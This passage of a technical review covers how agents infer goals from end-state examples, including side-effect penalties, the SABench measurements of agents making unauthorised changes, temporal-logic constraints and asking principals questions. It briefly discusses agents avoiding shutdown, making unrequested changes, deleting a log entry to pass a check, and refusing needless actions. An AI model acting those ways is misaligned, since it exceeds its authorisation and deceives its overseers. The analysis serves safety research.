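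Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes the incentive to put the vase back, but also the incentive to make wanted repairs. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping, after which the wind could knock over a vase indoors. If the penalty is based on what would happen if the agent did nothing more, the agent is penalized for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and gains nothing by closing it. Lindner et al. conclude that no existing baseline permits the wanted kind of undoing while preventing the unwanted kind. Doing nothing also isn't always a safe comparison, for example when the agent is driving a car. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) treats the baseline as what happens by default, and leaves the choice of baseline to future research.

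Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, generalise reachability from states to rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions R₁, R₂ and so on, and penalises actions that change how well it could do on them:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward of type *i* that the agent could expect after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra rewards don't have to resemble what the principal wants. In small grid worlds, five randomly generated rewards were enough to prevent the tested side effect, presumably because an irreversible change affects many aims at once.

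Unlike relative reachability, this penalty counts gains as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this so that an agent would have no incentive to preserve its ability to earn rewards by avoiding shutdown. The drawback is that the agent would also be penalized for freeing a jammed window, which would please most principals. In their tests, λ above 1 stopped the agent from finishing the task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced every extra reward to zero, so the penalty was λ and the agent received 1 − λ for succeeding.

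A planner can also protect what other people and animals might want to do. Klassen and colleagues score a plan by the goals it takes away from others:

score(π) = Σ w(G, i) · [agent i can no longer achieve G after π]

The bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not. The sum covers goals that were achievable at the start, and w(G, i) is the importance of each. In the paper's example, a robot truck leaks oil wherever it drives, and a beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. Driving straight to the factory blocks all three of the animals' possible goals. The truck can also clean as many as three patches, and a plan that does this blocks only one goal.

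The score treats every listed goal as worth protecting. If a raccoon could climb through the open kitchen window to get at the food, closing the window would keep it from reaching that goal, so the agent would reopen the window after laying the table. Giving the raccoon's goal a weight of zero would fix this, but whoever sets the weights must already know that the principal doesn't want a raccoon in the kitchen.

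### Setting the strength of the penalty

All of these methods except Klassen and colleagues' need someone to choose how heavily to weight the penalty. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans warn that if ordinary actions have many unpredictable consequences, a strong penalty makes the agent do nothing, while a weak one may fail to stop real damage.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust λ while the agent works. They generalise attainable utility preservation by replacing the Q-values with any scores *q* that rate actions, such as the output of a smaller model that checks for safety. The agent chooses the action that maximises

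U(s, a) − λ · Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is its own estimate of the action's value and a₀ is a cautious default action. After each step it observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and updates λ:

λ_new = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the rate of bad outcomes the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ changes. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.1, a bad outcome raises λ by 0.095 and each harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless steps cancel one bad one. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss falls to α or below, even if circumstances change unpredictably. They assume that a large enough λ makes the agent fall back on the default action, and that this action is safe enough.

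This replaces guesswork about λ with a target that people can understand. But someone or something has to report the loss after every action, and the photographs don't provide this information. If nobody notices a scratch, the action that caused it counts as harmless and the agent becomes slightly less cautious. An average is also not very reassuring when the damage is permanent, since a 5 per cent rate of bad evenings could mean a broken vase every three weeks.

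### Extra changes by language-model agents

Software agents based on language models now provide measurements of how often such side effects happen. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers tested 11 models on SABench, a set of 201 office tasks that involve email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a goal and a separate list of changes the user has authorised. The benchmark counts as collateral damage

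set(W) \ (A_explicit ∪ A_implicit)

which means every successful change W that is neither on the task's explicit list nor among a few routine ones, such as marking an email as read after replying to it. The evaluation program works from a log of the agent's actions, without another language model as judge.

In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software problem. A ticket about the same problem is open in another system. Four of the 11 models sent the reply and also added an unrequested comment to the ticket.

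Overall, models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of runs. The rates differ widely between the four types of trap in the tasks:

| Trap | Example | Runs with unauthorised changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity | Two of Alice's emails fit the request to forward one, and the agent picks one without asking | 38.8% |
| Overreach | The agent replies to a customer and also comments on a linked ticket | 11.0% |
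| Wrong target | The agent replies to an older or similar-looking email | 7.8% |
| Cascade | The agent moves a meeting and sends outside partners invitations nobody asked for | 6.5% |

The three unambiguous types average 8.4 per cent. Among runs that met the goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change, but 192 of those 252 runs were on ambiguous tasks, which have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as having met the goal. On the unambiguous tasks alone, the figure is 4.1 per cent (60 of 1,477 successful runs). This is the better estimate of how often an agent does the job and something extra, because an unauthorised change on an ambiguous task, such as forwarding the wrong email, is more a mistake about the goal than a side effect.

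What counts as authorised is partly a matter of opinion. Three people judged 106 of the changes without seeing how the benchmark had classified them. They reached a clear majority on 78, and that majority matched the benchmark on 72. Excluding extra changes to objects the agent was already allowed to edit would lower the overall rate from 15.2 to 13.3 per cent. Counting only changes visible outside the organisation would make it 7.6 per cent. The benchmark measures permission, not harm, so a stray internal comment counts as much as an email to the wrong customer. Each model attempted each task only once.

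The results show that checking only whether the goal was met misses some unauthorised changes, and that a model's success rate is a poor guide to how many it makes. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88 per cent of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. The models worked from written instructions, not examples of finished work, so the results don't show how often an agent would misread a set of end states. An agent that learned from examples would lack the word "reply", which limits what the user asked for, but it might have seen several finished cases in which nobody had commented on the ticket. It is hard to say whether it would do better than an agent given instructions.

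### What a comparison of before and after can catch

Some evaluators now check separately for extra changes. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that judges whether an agent has completed a task on the web. The system writes its criteria from the task description alone, before examining the agent's actions. These criteria can't list every way a task might go wrong, so the system goes through the record again to check for unrequested changes, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. It uses screenshots from the whole run because the last few may not show an important change.

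Rosset and colleagues report that their system almost never accepts a failed run, whereas two earlier systems accepted at least 45 and 22 per cent of failures. These figures measure overall success, so they don't show how many side effects the extra pass finds.

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a benchmark of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Grading relies mainly on the final state. An agent can use any valid sequence of actions, but it fails if the database ends up with a wrong, missing or extra change. For example, an agent that updates a claim must not also alter the customer's coverage. Claude Opus 5, the most successful model, passed 66.5 per cent of attempts. On average, 10.3 per cent of a model's failures came from changes that left the database in the wrong state, but that figure combines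 extra changes with incorrect ones.

The table compares what an evaluator could learn from a log of the agent's changes, like the one SABench uses, with what it could learn from the complete database before and after a run.

| Event | Before and after | Log of changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent comments on a linked ticket | Visible | Visible |
| The agent cancels a meeting, then restores it exactly | Not visible | Visible |
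| The agent reads a confidential message | Not visible, unless the database records reading | Not visible |
| A colleague edits a ticket during the run | Visible, but may look like the agent's work | Not in the log |
| The agent affects something that neither record covers | Not visible | Not visible |

A before-and-after comparison is good at finding lasting changes to recorded facts, provided nobody else is making changes at the same time. In the kitchen, it would find a broken vase or an open window. The principal's photographs show other evenings, so the agent would have to take its own "before" picture of the room before it starts.

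## Path constraints, order and timing

Examples of end states, like before-and-after comparisons, miss anything an agent does and then undoes. A principal may care which route the agent takes, what it does first or when it finishes, but photographs of the end state may show none of this, and adding more photographs doesn't necessarily help.

### What no number of end states can settle

Suppose two specifications, A and B, accept different histories. For each specification, adding up the probabilities of all the histories that end in state *s* gives the probability of a photograph of *s*. Suppose these totals are the same for A and B:

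P(s | A) = P(s | B) for every state s

If the histories behind the photographs are independent, the probability of *n* photographs is the product of their separate probabilities. Each factor is the same under A and B, so the products are equal too:

P(s₁, …, sₙ | A) = P(s₁ | A) · … · P(sₙ | A) = P(s₁ | B) · … · P(sₙ | B) = P(s₁, …, sₙ | B)

The two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, which leaves

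P(A | s₁, …, sₙ) / P(B | s₁, …, sₙ) = P(A) / P(B)

The agent's odds between A and B stay the same however large *n* is. A cleverer method wouldn't help, because any set of photographs is equally likely under A and B. If A and B are equally likely to begin with, no method can pick the right one more than half the time.

For example, suppose someone has mopped the floor between the cupboard and the table. Specification A is "lay the table", and specification B is "lay the table without crossing the wet floor". The direct route crosses the wet patch, and walking around it takes 2 more units of effort. At β = 1, a person with specification A walks around with probability 0.12, while a person with specification B always does. The floor has dried by the time the principal takes the photograph, so the photograph is equally likely under A and B. By contrast, with a vase on the direct route, an intact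 vase was 8.4 times as likely if the person cared about it, because crossing would have broken it.

The proof holds only if the two distributions match exactly. If the longer route passes the lamp switch and people sometimes brush against it, the lamp might end up on in 60 per cent of photographs under B and 50 per cent under A. The photographs would then help distinguish B from A, but it would take about 150 of them, on average, to favour B by 20 to 1.

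End states can also rule out some conditions on the path. "The lamp stays on throughout" requires the lamp to be on at the end, so the second kitchen photograph, where the lamp is off, rules it out. "The window stays closed throughout" remains possible, as does the weaker condition "the window is closed at the end".

In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) define a goal as a preference over distributions of experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. Someone who only wants to reach the park can treat every route there as equivalent. If they also want coffee on the way, the routes split into those that pass the café and those that don't. A photograph of the person in the park doesn't show which kind of route they took.

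### A language for conditions on histories

Linear temporal logic is the formal language in which Greenman and colleagues found people making frequent errors. De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, examine a version for histories that end, known as LTLf. A history, or trace, is a sequence of states numbered from 0 to the last step. The formulas combine ordinary facts with four operators:

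| Operator | Name | True at step *i* if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X p | next | there is a step *i* + 1, and p is true at that step |
| F p | eventually | p is true at step *i* or some later step |
| G p | always | p is true at step *i* and every later step |
| p U q | until | q is true at some step *j*, no earlier than *i*, and p is true at every step from *i* up to *j* − 1 |

A history satisfies a formula if the formula is true at step 0. The formula ¬X true, usually abbreviated to Last, is true only at the final step, because no step follows it. An ordinary goal such as "table laid" therefore becomes F(Last ∧ laid).

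Planning languages have similar operators. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extended the standard planning language PDDL so that users could constrain the states a plan passes through, either strictly or as a preference. The table gives five kitchen requirements in both notations. "Laid" means that the cup, plate and fork are all on the table, and "wet" means that the agent is standing on the wet floor.

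| Requirement | LTLf formula | PDDL3 operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never cross the wet floor | G ¬wet | always |
| Put out the cup before the plate | ¬plate U cup | sometime-before |
| Lay the table within three steps | laid ∨ X(laid ∨ X(laid ∨ X laid)) | within |
| Keep the window closed until noon | closed U noon | hold-during |
| Visit the sink on the way | F sink | sometime |

The formula for the cup and plate works because the agent moves one item at a time. If the agent could carry both, they could reach the table in the same step and the formula would still hold. The deadline formula counts steps because LTLf has no clock. *Handling PDDL3.0 State Trajectory Constraints with Temporal Landmarks* (2017) instead represents a deadline as a pair (p, t), meaning that the agent must achieve fact p within t time units. For the window, the model needs an extra fact that becomes true at noon.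 A history that ends at eleven doesn't satisfy the formula, even if the window was closed all morning.

Planning.wiki, an online guide to planning languages, also describes an operator called always-within. It requires that whenever one condition becomes true, another must follow within a set time. A principal could use it to let someone air the room, as long as they close the window within ten minutes.

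All three photographs are compatible with each of the five requirements, but also with a history that broke all of them. For example, someone could have crossed the wet floor, put out the plate first, taken an hour, opened the window for only part of the morning, and never gone near the sink.

### When, for how long, and when to stop

A timing requirement can leave open when the table has to be ready, how long it has to stay ready, whether reaching that state once is enough, and when the agent's job is over. The answers affect what the agent should do after the table is laid.

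| What the principal wants | What the agent should do once the table is laid |
| --- | --- |
| The table laid at some point | Anything, including clearing it again |
| The table laid when the agent stops | Stop |
| The table laid by seven | Anything, if it finished in time |
| The table laid from seven to eight | Replace anything that goes missing before eight |
| The table laid from then on | Keep watching it indefinitely |

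The first and third rows are achievement goals, which the agent only has to reach. The last two are maintenance goals, which it also has to preserve. Suppose someone finishes laying the table at half past six and nobody touches it again. That history satisfies every row, so an undated photograph of the table gives the agent no reason to prefer one row over another. A table first laid at nine would look the same in the photograph, although it would have been too late for both the deadline and dinner.

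Maintenance is particularly awkward to express for histories that end. If a history goes on forever, "always eventually laid" allows people to clear the table as long as someone lays it again, while "eventually always laid" requires it to stay laid from some point on. De Giacomo and Vardi show that in LTLf, where histories are finite, both formulas only require the table to be laid at the last step. An agent that decides when the history ends can therefore satisfy either one by laying the table and stopping at once. A principal who wants the table to stay laid through dinner has to specify that period separately.

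Learning methods often settle these questions by default. Eysenbach and colleagues' Recursive Classification of Examples maximises the chance of success at a randomly chosen future step, with earlier steps more likely to be chosen. At their setting of γ = 0.99, an agent that lays the table at step 3 and leaves it scores 0.97. If it clears the table at step 10, it scores only 0.07, and if it doesn't finish laying the table until step 100, it scores 0.37. The method therefore favours a table that is ready early and stays ready, which suits many households but not one that needs the table for something else until seven.

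### Inferring constraints from trajectories

When the agent can see the whole path, it can ask why someone avoided an easier one. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a model of the environment and a known reward, such as a preference for short routes. They then look for the prohibition that best explains the demonstrations. If *C* is a set of forbidden states and actions, the probability of *N* independent demonstrations that all obey it is

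P(D | C) = Π exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C)ᴺ

where R(ξ) is the reward of demonstration ξ and Z(C) adds up exp(R) over every permitted trajectory. Forbidding more trajectories makes Z(C) smaller, so the remaining ones become more probable. The best constraint is the one that excludes the most probable behaviour without excluding any demonstration.

In the kitchen, as with the vase, a rule against crossing the wet floor makes each detour about 8.4 times as likely. Three videos of independent detours would therefore multiply the odds of such a rule by about 590, whereas three photographs would leave them unchanged.

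Taken literally, the formula always favours forbidding everything nobody demonstrated, much as the size principle favours the most specific goal. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by considering only simple constraints, each of which forbids one state, one action or one feature of the environment. In each round, their algorithm adds the constraint that excludes the most of the remaining probability. It stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated behaviour. Scobee and Sastry prove that after two rounds the algorithm has excluded at least 75 per cent as much probability as the best pair of constraints would. For longer lists, the guaranteed share never falls below about 63 per cent.

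The first test of the method used a 9 × 9 grid and 100 simulated demonstrations of a journey from one bottom corner to the other. The inferred constraints matched real ones, but the method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. A journey to the bottom-right corner would rarely include that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations didn't suggest a ban. With few demonstrations and a lenient stopping rule, the method often inferred constraints that didn't exist, even though its predictions fitted the demonstrations closely.

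In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry had already learned a reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The method correctly placed an obstacle in the middle, but also marked three squares where there was none. It didn't mark every square of the real obstacle, because the squares it marked were enough to make people unlikely to enter the rest.

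All the volunteers were walking to the same place, so their final positions would be the same with or without the obstacle. From those positions alone, the method could learn only that the destination was not forbidden.

The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint. If one person in a hundred crosses the wet floor, the method can't infer that crossing is forbidden, even though the other 99 walk around it. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the approach to actions with uncertain outcomes, such as crossing a floor that is only sometimes slippery, and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk at the same time.

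### Learning temporal formulas

Scobee and Sastry's constraints specify what to avoid, but not the order in which to do things. Other methods search for a temporal formula that fits the recorded traces. In *Learning Linear Temporal Properties*, Neider and Gavran (2018) turn this search into a series of logic problems for a standard solver and find the smallest formula that accepts all the positive traces and rejects all the negative ones. A second algorithm, which combines the solver with decision trees, can handle hundreds of examples but does not guarantee the smallest formula. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (2024) and *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) still define the task by positive and negative traces.

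A principal who supplies only acceptable examples gives the learner no negative traces. Roy, Gaglione and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only*, point out that the smallest formula that fits is then "true", which accepts everything. A learner that looks for the strictest formula will accept only the traces it has seen. Roy and colleagues therefore limit the formula's size and look for one that fits every example, with no stricter formula within the limit that also fits them all. Their main algorithm starts from "true" and repeatedly uses a solver to find another formula that fits. If the new formula is stricter, it replaces the old one. Otherwise the algorithm generates an artificial negative trace to steer the search elsewhere.

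Roy and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 common patterns, such as "p never happens after q", with 10,000 positive traces for each. For five patterns, the learned formula was at least as strict as the true one. For the other seven, it accepted some traces that the true formula rejects. The tests used a shortened version of the algorithm that doesn't guarantee the strictest formula, so a complete search might do better. They also applied the algorithm to simulated drone flights, where it learned readable rules such as "either the drone always glides, or it never does".

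A photograph is a trace with one state. On such a trace, "eventually laid", "always laid" and "laid" are true in the same cases. The formula p U q is true whenever q is, regardless of p, and "next" is always false because there is no next step. Every formula the learner considers is therefore equivalent to an ordinary condition on a state, however many photographs it receives. The learner might return "always laid", but the examples would contain no evidence for "always".

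### Recognising temporal and hierarchical goals

A list of candidate temporal goals makes the task easier. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (Pereira, Fuggitti and colleagues, 2023) extends Ramírez and Geffner's approach to such lists, in settings where actions can have several outcomes. A planner works out how to achieve each candidate goal. The recogniser then estimates how far each observed action is from completing the goal and adds a penalty when two observations come in an order the plans don't allow.

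Some candidate goals in the household domain involve the same facts in a different order, such as wiping a desk and then putting a book on it, or the reverse. The tests covered several types of goal on six domains, with about 390 problems per type. The table shows how often the recogniser chose the true goal.

| Actions observed | p, then q | p until q | p now, and q at some earlier point | p now, and no q since r |
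| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 30% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| 50% | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

For goals of the form "p, then q", 10 per cent of the actions was about two actions on average, so a success rate of 0.68 with four candidates is quite good. The formula for these goals, F(p ∧ X F q), is looser than the English, because it requires q to be true at some step after p but allows q to have been true before p as well. If the book was already on the desk when someone wiped the desk, and it stays there for one more step, the history also satisfies "wiped, then book". The until formula from the kitchen table is a safer way to express order.

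A photograph of the first desk, wiped and with a book on it, would show which desk the person was working on. It would rule out candidates about a cup on the second desk, but it would not change the odds between the two orders for the first desk.

Some goals are easier to describe as tasks than as conditions. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, use hierarchical task networks, in which a task such as "make soup" breaks down into smaller ones such as "pick up the onion", "chop the onion" and "cook". It is the first planning-based method to assign probabilities to goals of this kind. The likelihood has three parts:

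1. the probability that someone with this goal would break the task down in a particular way, with cheaper ways more likely
2. the probability of carrying out the resulting steps in a particular order
3. the probability of the observed actions, given that the person may not have finished

Adding up every possibility would take too long, so the method compares the best explanation that includes the observations with the best one that ignores them.

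In the main test, someone was preparing one of more than 1,000 combinations of starter, main course and dessert, and the recogniser was given every action up to some point. The older recogniser returns the first goal it finds that explains the observations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Share of the plan seen | Older recogniser | New method, top choice | New method, true goal in top three |
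| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 6.0 | 10.5 | 19.8 |
| 40% | 32.6 | 44.0 | 71.8 |
| 60% | 80.9 | 75.5 | 97.4 |
| 80% | 91.5 | 80.3 | 96.3 |

The new method's top choice is better than the older recogniser's early on and worse later. Zhang and colleagues attribute the later results to the test plans, which were optimal and therefore suited the older recogniser. The new method's top-three figures are much higher, but comparing them with a recogniser that gives a single answer isn't quite fair. They are more useful as a sign that the new method could supply a short list of goals for someone to choose from.

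A single stray action can also make the older recogniser infer a goal the person doesn't have. When Zhang and colleagues added putting milk in another pot to a recording of someone making spaghetti carbonara, the recogniser inferred that the cook was making vanilla pudding as well. In theory, the new method can treat the milk as irrelevant, but they couldn't test this because they had no planner that could do it.

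The method takes actions as input, so it would need changes to use a photograph. For this test, a photograph of the finished meal might work better than the actions because it would show the courses directly, but it would not show how the cook made them. If the principal wants soup made from a freshly chopped onion, and soup from a packet looks the same, the photograph fits both task networks.

### Letting the state record the history

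The proof at the start of the section doesn't apply when the two distributions of final states differ, which happens whenever the final state contains some record of how it came about.

A timestamp is the simplest record. Suppose that without a deadline people are equally likely to finish laying the table at any time between five and ten in the evening, and with a seven o'clock deadline at any time between five and seven. Each photograph stamped before seven is 2.5 times as likely if there is a deadline, and three from separate evenings are together about 16 times as likely. The stamps would look the same in a household that has no deadline but likes to eat early, and they don't show how long the table has to stay laid.

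Other records are less precise. A receipt in the walker's pocket shows that they stopped at the café, but not whether coffee was part of their goal or they bought it only to get change for the bus. A worn path across a carpet shows that people often walk there, but not whether anyone did on the evening a photograph was taken.

A log can record exactly the event the principal cares about. Add a fact called "crossed" to the kitchen, and update it at every step:

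crossedₜ₊₁ = crossedₜ ∨ wetₜ₊₁

Assuming the agent starts on dry floor, "crossed" is false at first, becomes true the first time the agent steps on the wet patch, and stays true after that. At the last step, "crossed" is therefore false exactly when "wet" was false at every step, so the path constraint G ¬wet is equivalent to the final-state condition ¬crossed. If each photograph includes the log, a clean entry is again 8.4 times as likely from someone who avoids the wet floor on purpose. The other requirements need similar facts, such as "plate came out first" and "window opened before noon", and the deadline needs a step counter.

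This works for any formula in LTLf. Each formula has an equivalent automaton, a machine that reads the history one state at a time and ends in an accepting condition if the history satisfies the formula. Pereira and colleagues add the automaton's condition to the planning model as extra facts. They prove that the agent can achieve the temporal goal exactly when it can reach an accepting condition in the new model. The goal then concerns only the final state, although that state may be much larger. Roy and colleagues note that the automaton's size can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

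The encoding has two safeguards that a real log may lack. After every ordinary action, the model must update the automaton before the agent can act again, so the record is complete. Ordinary actions also can't change the automaton's facts, so the agent can't alter the record.

Without the first safeguard, the log is weaker evidence. If a floor sensor misses half of all crossings, someone who ignores the wet floor leaves a clean log 56 per cent of the time, so each clean log favours the prohibition by only 1.8 to 1. If the sensor covers only one side of the wet patch, an agent can meet the goal "table laid, log clean" by crossing on the other side.

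The second safeguard matters even when the sensor is perfect. Laying the table takes 3 units of effort by the direct route across the wet floor and 5 by the detour. If deleting a log entry takes 1 unit, the easiest way to end with a laid table and a clean log is to cross the wet floor and delete the entry, for a total of 4.

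## Choosing examples, asking questions and acting under ambiguity

A few different photographs would remove most of the ambiguity that the three kitchen photographs leave. The agent can also ask for the evidence it lacks, or look for a plan that works whatever the answer is.

### Photographs that vary the right facts

If the principal adds a photograph of a laid table with the window open and marks it acceptable, this rules out every conjunctive goal that requires a closed window, which is 16 of the 32 candidates. If the photograph also shows the vase in pieces, only eight remain, one for each subset of cup, plate and fork.

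A rejected photograph is most useful when it is a near miss, meaning that the room it shows differs from an acceptable one in a single fact. If the principal rejects a room whose only fault is a missing fork, the goal must require the fork. If the window is also open, the rejection shows only that the goal requires the fork, a closed window or both. This eliminates the eight goals that require neither and leaves 24.

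A teacher can therefore vary all the irrelevant facts in one acceptable photograph, but needs a separate near miss for each fact that matters. For the goal "cup, plate and fork on the table", that means one extra acceptable photograph and three near misses. An edited picture can show the vase broken without anyone having to break it. The labels have to be right, because a single wrong one can eliminate the true goal.

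### Teachers who choose examples to inform

In *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022) studied teachers who choose demonstrations that make their goal clear. In their opening example, a green and a red block lie close together and a blue one lies further away. The teacher wants the blue block near the green one. Moving the blue block over would put it near both, so the learner couldn't tell which one mattered. A better teacher moves the green block to the blue one, away from the red. A photograph of the result would also show this difference.

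The teachers and learners in the experiments were simulated robot arms with 35 possible goals for three blocks. A pedagogical teacher earned an extra reward in training whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. In 500 situations where two goals could be confused, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for an ordinary teacher. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues gave the same kind of reward to some learners, which they call pragmatic. The table shows how often each learner inferred the teacher's goal correctly.

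| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 per goal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary teacher, ordinary learner | 31% | 75% |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 61% | 76% |
| Pedagogical teacher, ordinary learner | 50% | 80% |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 69% | 85% |

With few demonstrations, the learner's extra training helped more than the teacher's. Even the smaller number of demonstrations was far more than three, and the teacher also told the learner whether each guess was right.

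The pragmatic learner got better at recognising goals in general, but it had no model of the teacher. The experiments therefore don't show what happens when a learner wrongly assumes that someone is teaching. The kitchen window example illustrates the risk. Suppose a principal who is teaching, and doesn't care about the window, would open it in at least one of the three photographs nine times out of ten. Finding it closed in all three then favours "cares" by 10 to 1, which gives a probability of 0.91 with equal priors. If the principal instead just photographed acceptable tables on three ordinary evenings, in a kitchen where the window is closed 90 per cent of the time, the probability should be 0.58. An agent that wrongly assumed a teacher would be far too sure that the principal wanted the window closed, and might refuse to let anyone open it.

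If the agent thinks teaching and ordinary snapshots are equally likely, it should settle on about 0.71. It could also ask the principal how they chose the photographs. The answer would affect its conclusions about every fact that stayed the same, so asking this may be a better use of one question than asking about the window.

### What people get wrong when they write the goal themselves

A principal could avoid choosing examples by stating the goal directly. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested how well people without AI expertise do this. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot carrying a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they specified the behaviour once as a goal, by listing facts to achieve, and once as a reward, by scoring actions taken while particular facts were true.

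Only 18 per cent of the goals were correct, compared with 47 per cent of the rewards. The most common mistake was to include something that was true only along the way, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down at the end. No plan can achieve such a goal. In a follow-up with five participants, the videos indicated when a fact stopped being true, and the figures rose to 73 per cent for goals and 67 per cent for rewards. Participants still found goals less work, taking 82 seconds on average to write one, compared with 149 for a reward.

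Rani and colleagues expected people to leave things out, but participants more often put too much in. According to the paper's text, 75 per cent of the incorrect goals contained wrong facts, although one of its tables labels these errors omissions.

A photograph of the finished room would prevent the suitcase mistake, because it can't show a fact that has stopped being true. But it would worsen the problem of including too much, because it also shows every incidental fact. The study didn't test end-state examples, so it can't establish which error would be worse. Another 15 participants saw a finished specification and picked which of three videos it would produce. They were right more than 90 per cent of the time for both goals and rewards, which suggests that an agent could usefully show the principal its inferred goal to check.

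### Asking about the most informative state

An agent can also show the principal a picture of a room and ask whether it would be acceptable. To choose the room, it can calculate the probability of a "yes" for each state *x*:

P(yes | x) = Σ P(G) · [x satisfies G]

The bracket is 1 if the state satisfies the goal and 0 otherwise. The most informative state is the one for which this probability is closest to 1/2. A laid table with the window open satisfies 16 of the 32 goals, so its probability is 1/2 if the goals are equally likely, and either answer halves the list. A bare table with the vase broken and the window open satisfies only the empty goal. The principal would almost certainly say no, and the agent would eliminate only one candidate.

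Five such questions, each changing one of the five shared facts, reduce the list from 32 goals to one, halving it each time. Fewer than five questions would not always be enough, because four yes/no answers can distinguish at most 16 goals. This again depends on the goal being a conjunction. If any set of states could be the goal, the agent would have to ask about each of the other 62 states separately.

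An agent that already has evidence can ask fewer questions. The planner comparison gave the cup, plate and fork a probability of 0.95 each and left the window and vase at 1/2, so the agent should ask about the window and vase first. After two answers, it would have one leading candidate with a probability of 0.86. Confirming the tableware with pictures would take three more questions, because each required item needs its own near miss. Asking in words whether the principal wants all three items would probably take only one.

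Netanyahu, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Generalizable Spatial Goal Representations via Graph-based Active Reward Learning*, built a system that asks about states after watching one demonstration. It represents a goal as a network of objects, with a link between any two whose relative position matters. It starts by assuming that every pair matters, and then repeats these steps:

1. Propose a change, such as dropping a link or allowing two objects to rotate around each other.
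2. Find a reachable arrangement that scores high under the new goal and low under the old one.
3. Ask whether this arrangement is acceptable.
4. Keep the change if the answer is yes, and otherwise go back to the last accepted arrangement.

One question can test several changes, such as moving a square away and rotating a triangle around a circle. A "yes" confirms both changes, but a "no" doesn't show which was wrong, as with the rejected photograph that had two faults. In a test where three people each answered 30 questions, the system correctly found that only the distance between two circles mattered. Each question took about a minute because the system had to retrain, so most householders would get impatient answering 30.

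A system needs more labels when it has no list of facts or objects to ask about. *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (Rahtz, Fang and colleagues, 2019) describes an interface that lets a user browse videos of an agent's behaviour and mark frames as good or bad examples of a state, such as a spacecraft that is level and almost still. Training a reliable classifier took roughly 400 examples for each state. The advantage is that the user doesn't have to produce the examples, because the agent's random behaviour supplies the first ones and its later behaviour supplies states that are harder to reach.

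### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent doesn't need to ask whether the principal cares about a feature, such as a window, that it would never change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) uses this to shorten the list of possible questions. Its agent divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group unchanged throughout its work unless it learns that it may change them. This is stricter than a condition on the end state, because it also rules out opening a window and closing it again.

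In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet, and others involve moving boxes or opening a door. The algorithm first plans as if the robot could change anything, and records what the plan would disturb. It then forbids some of those changes and plans again, repeating this until it finds no new features. One box and one door never appear in any of these plans, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

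If the agent may ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it chooses the one with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much better the agent could have done by asking a different question. Suppose there are three ways to lay the table. A slow plan that disturbs nothing has a cost of 9, a plan that leaves the window open has a cost of 6, and a plan that breaks the vase has a cost of 3. If the agent asks about the window but the principal would have allowed only a broken vase, the agent ends up with the slow plan and a regret of 6. If it asks about the vase, the worst case is that the principal would have allowed only an open window, for a regret of 3, so the agent asks about the vase.

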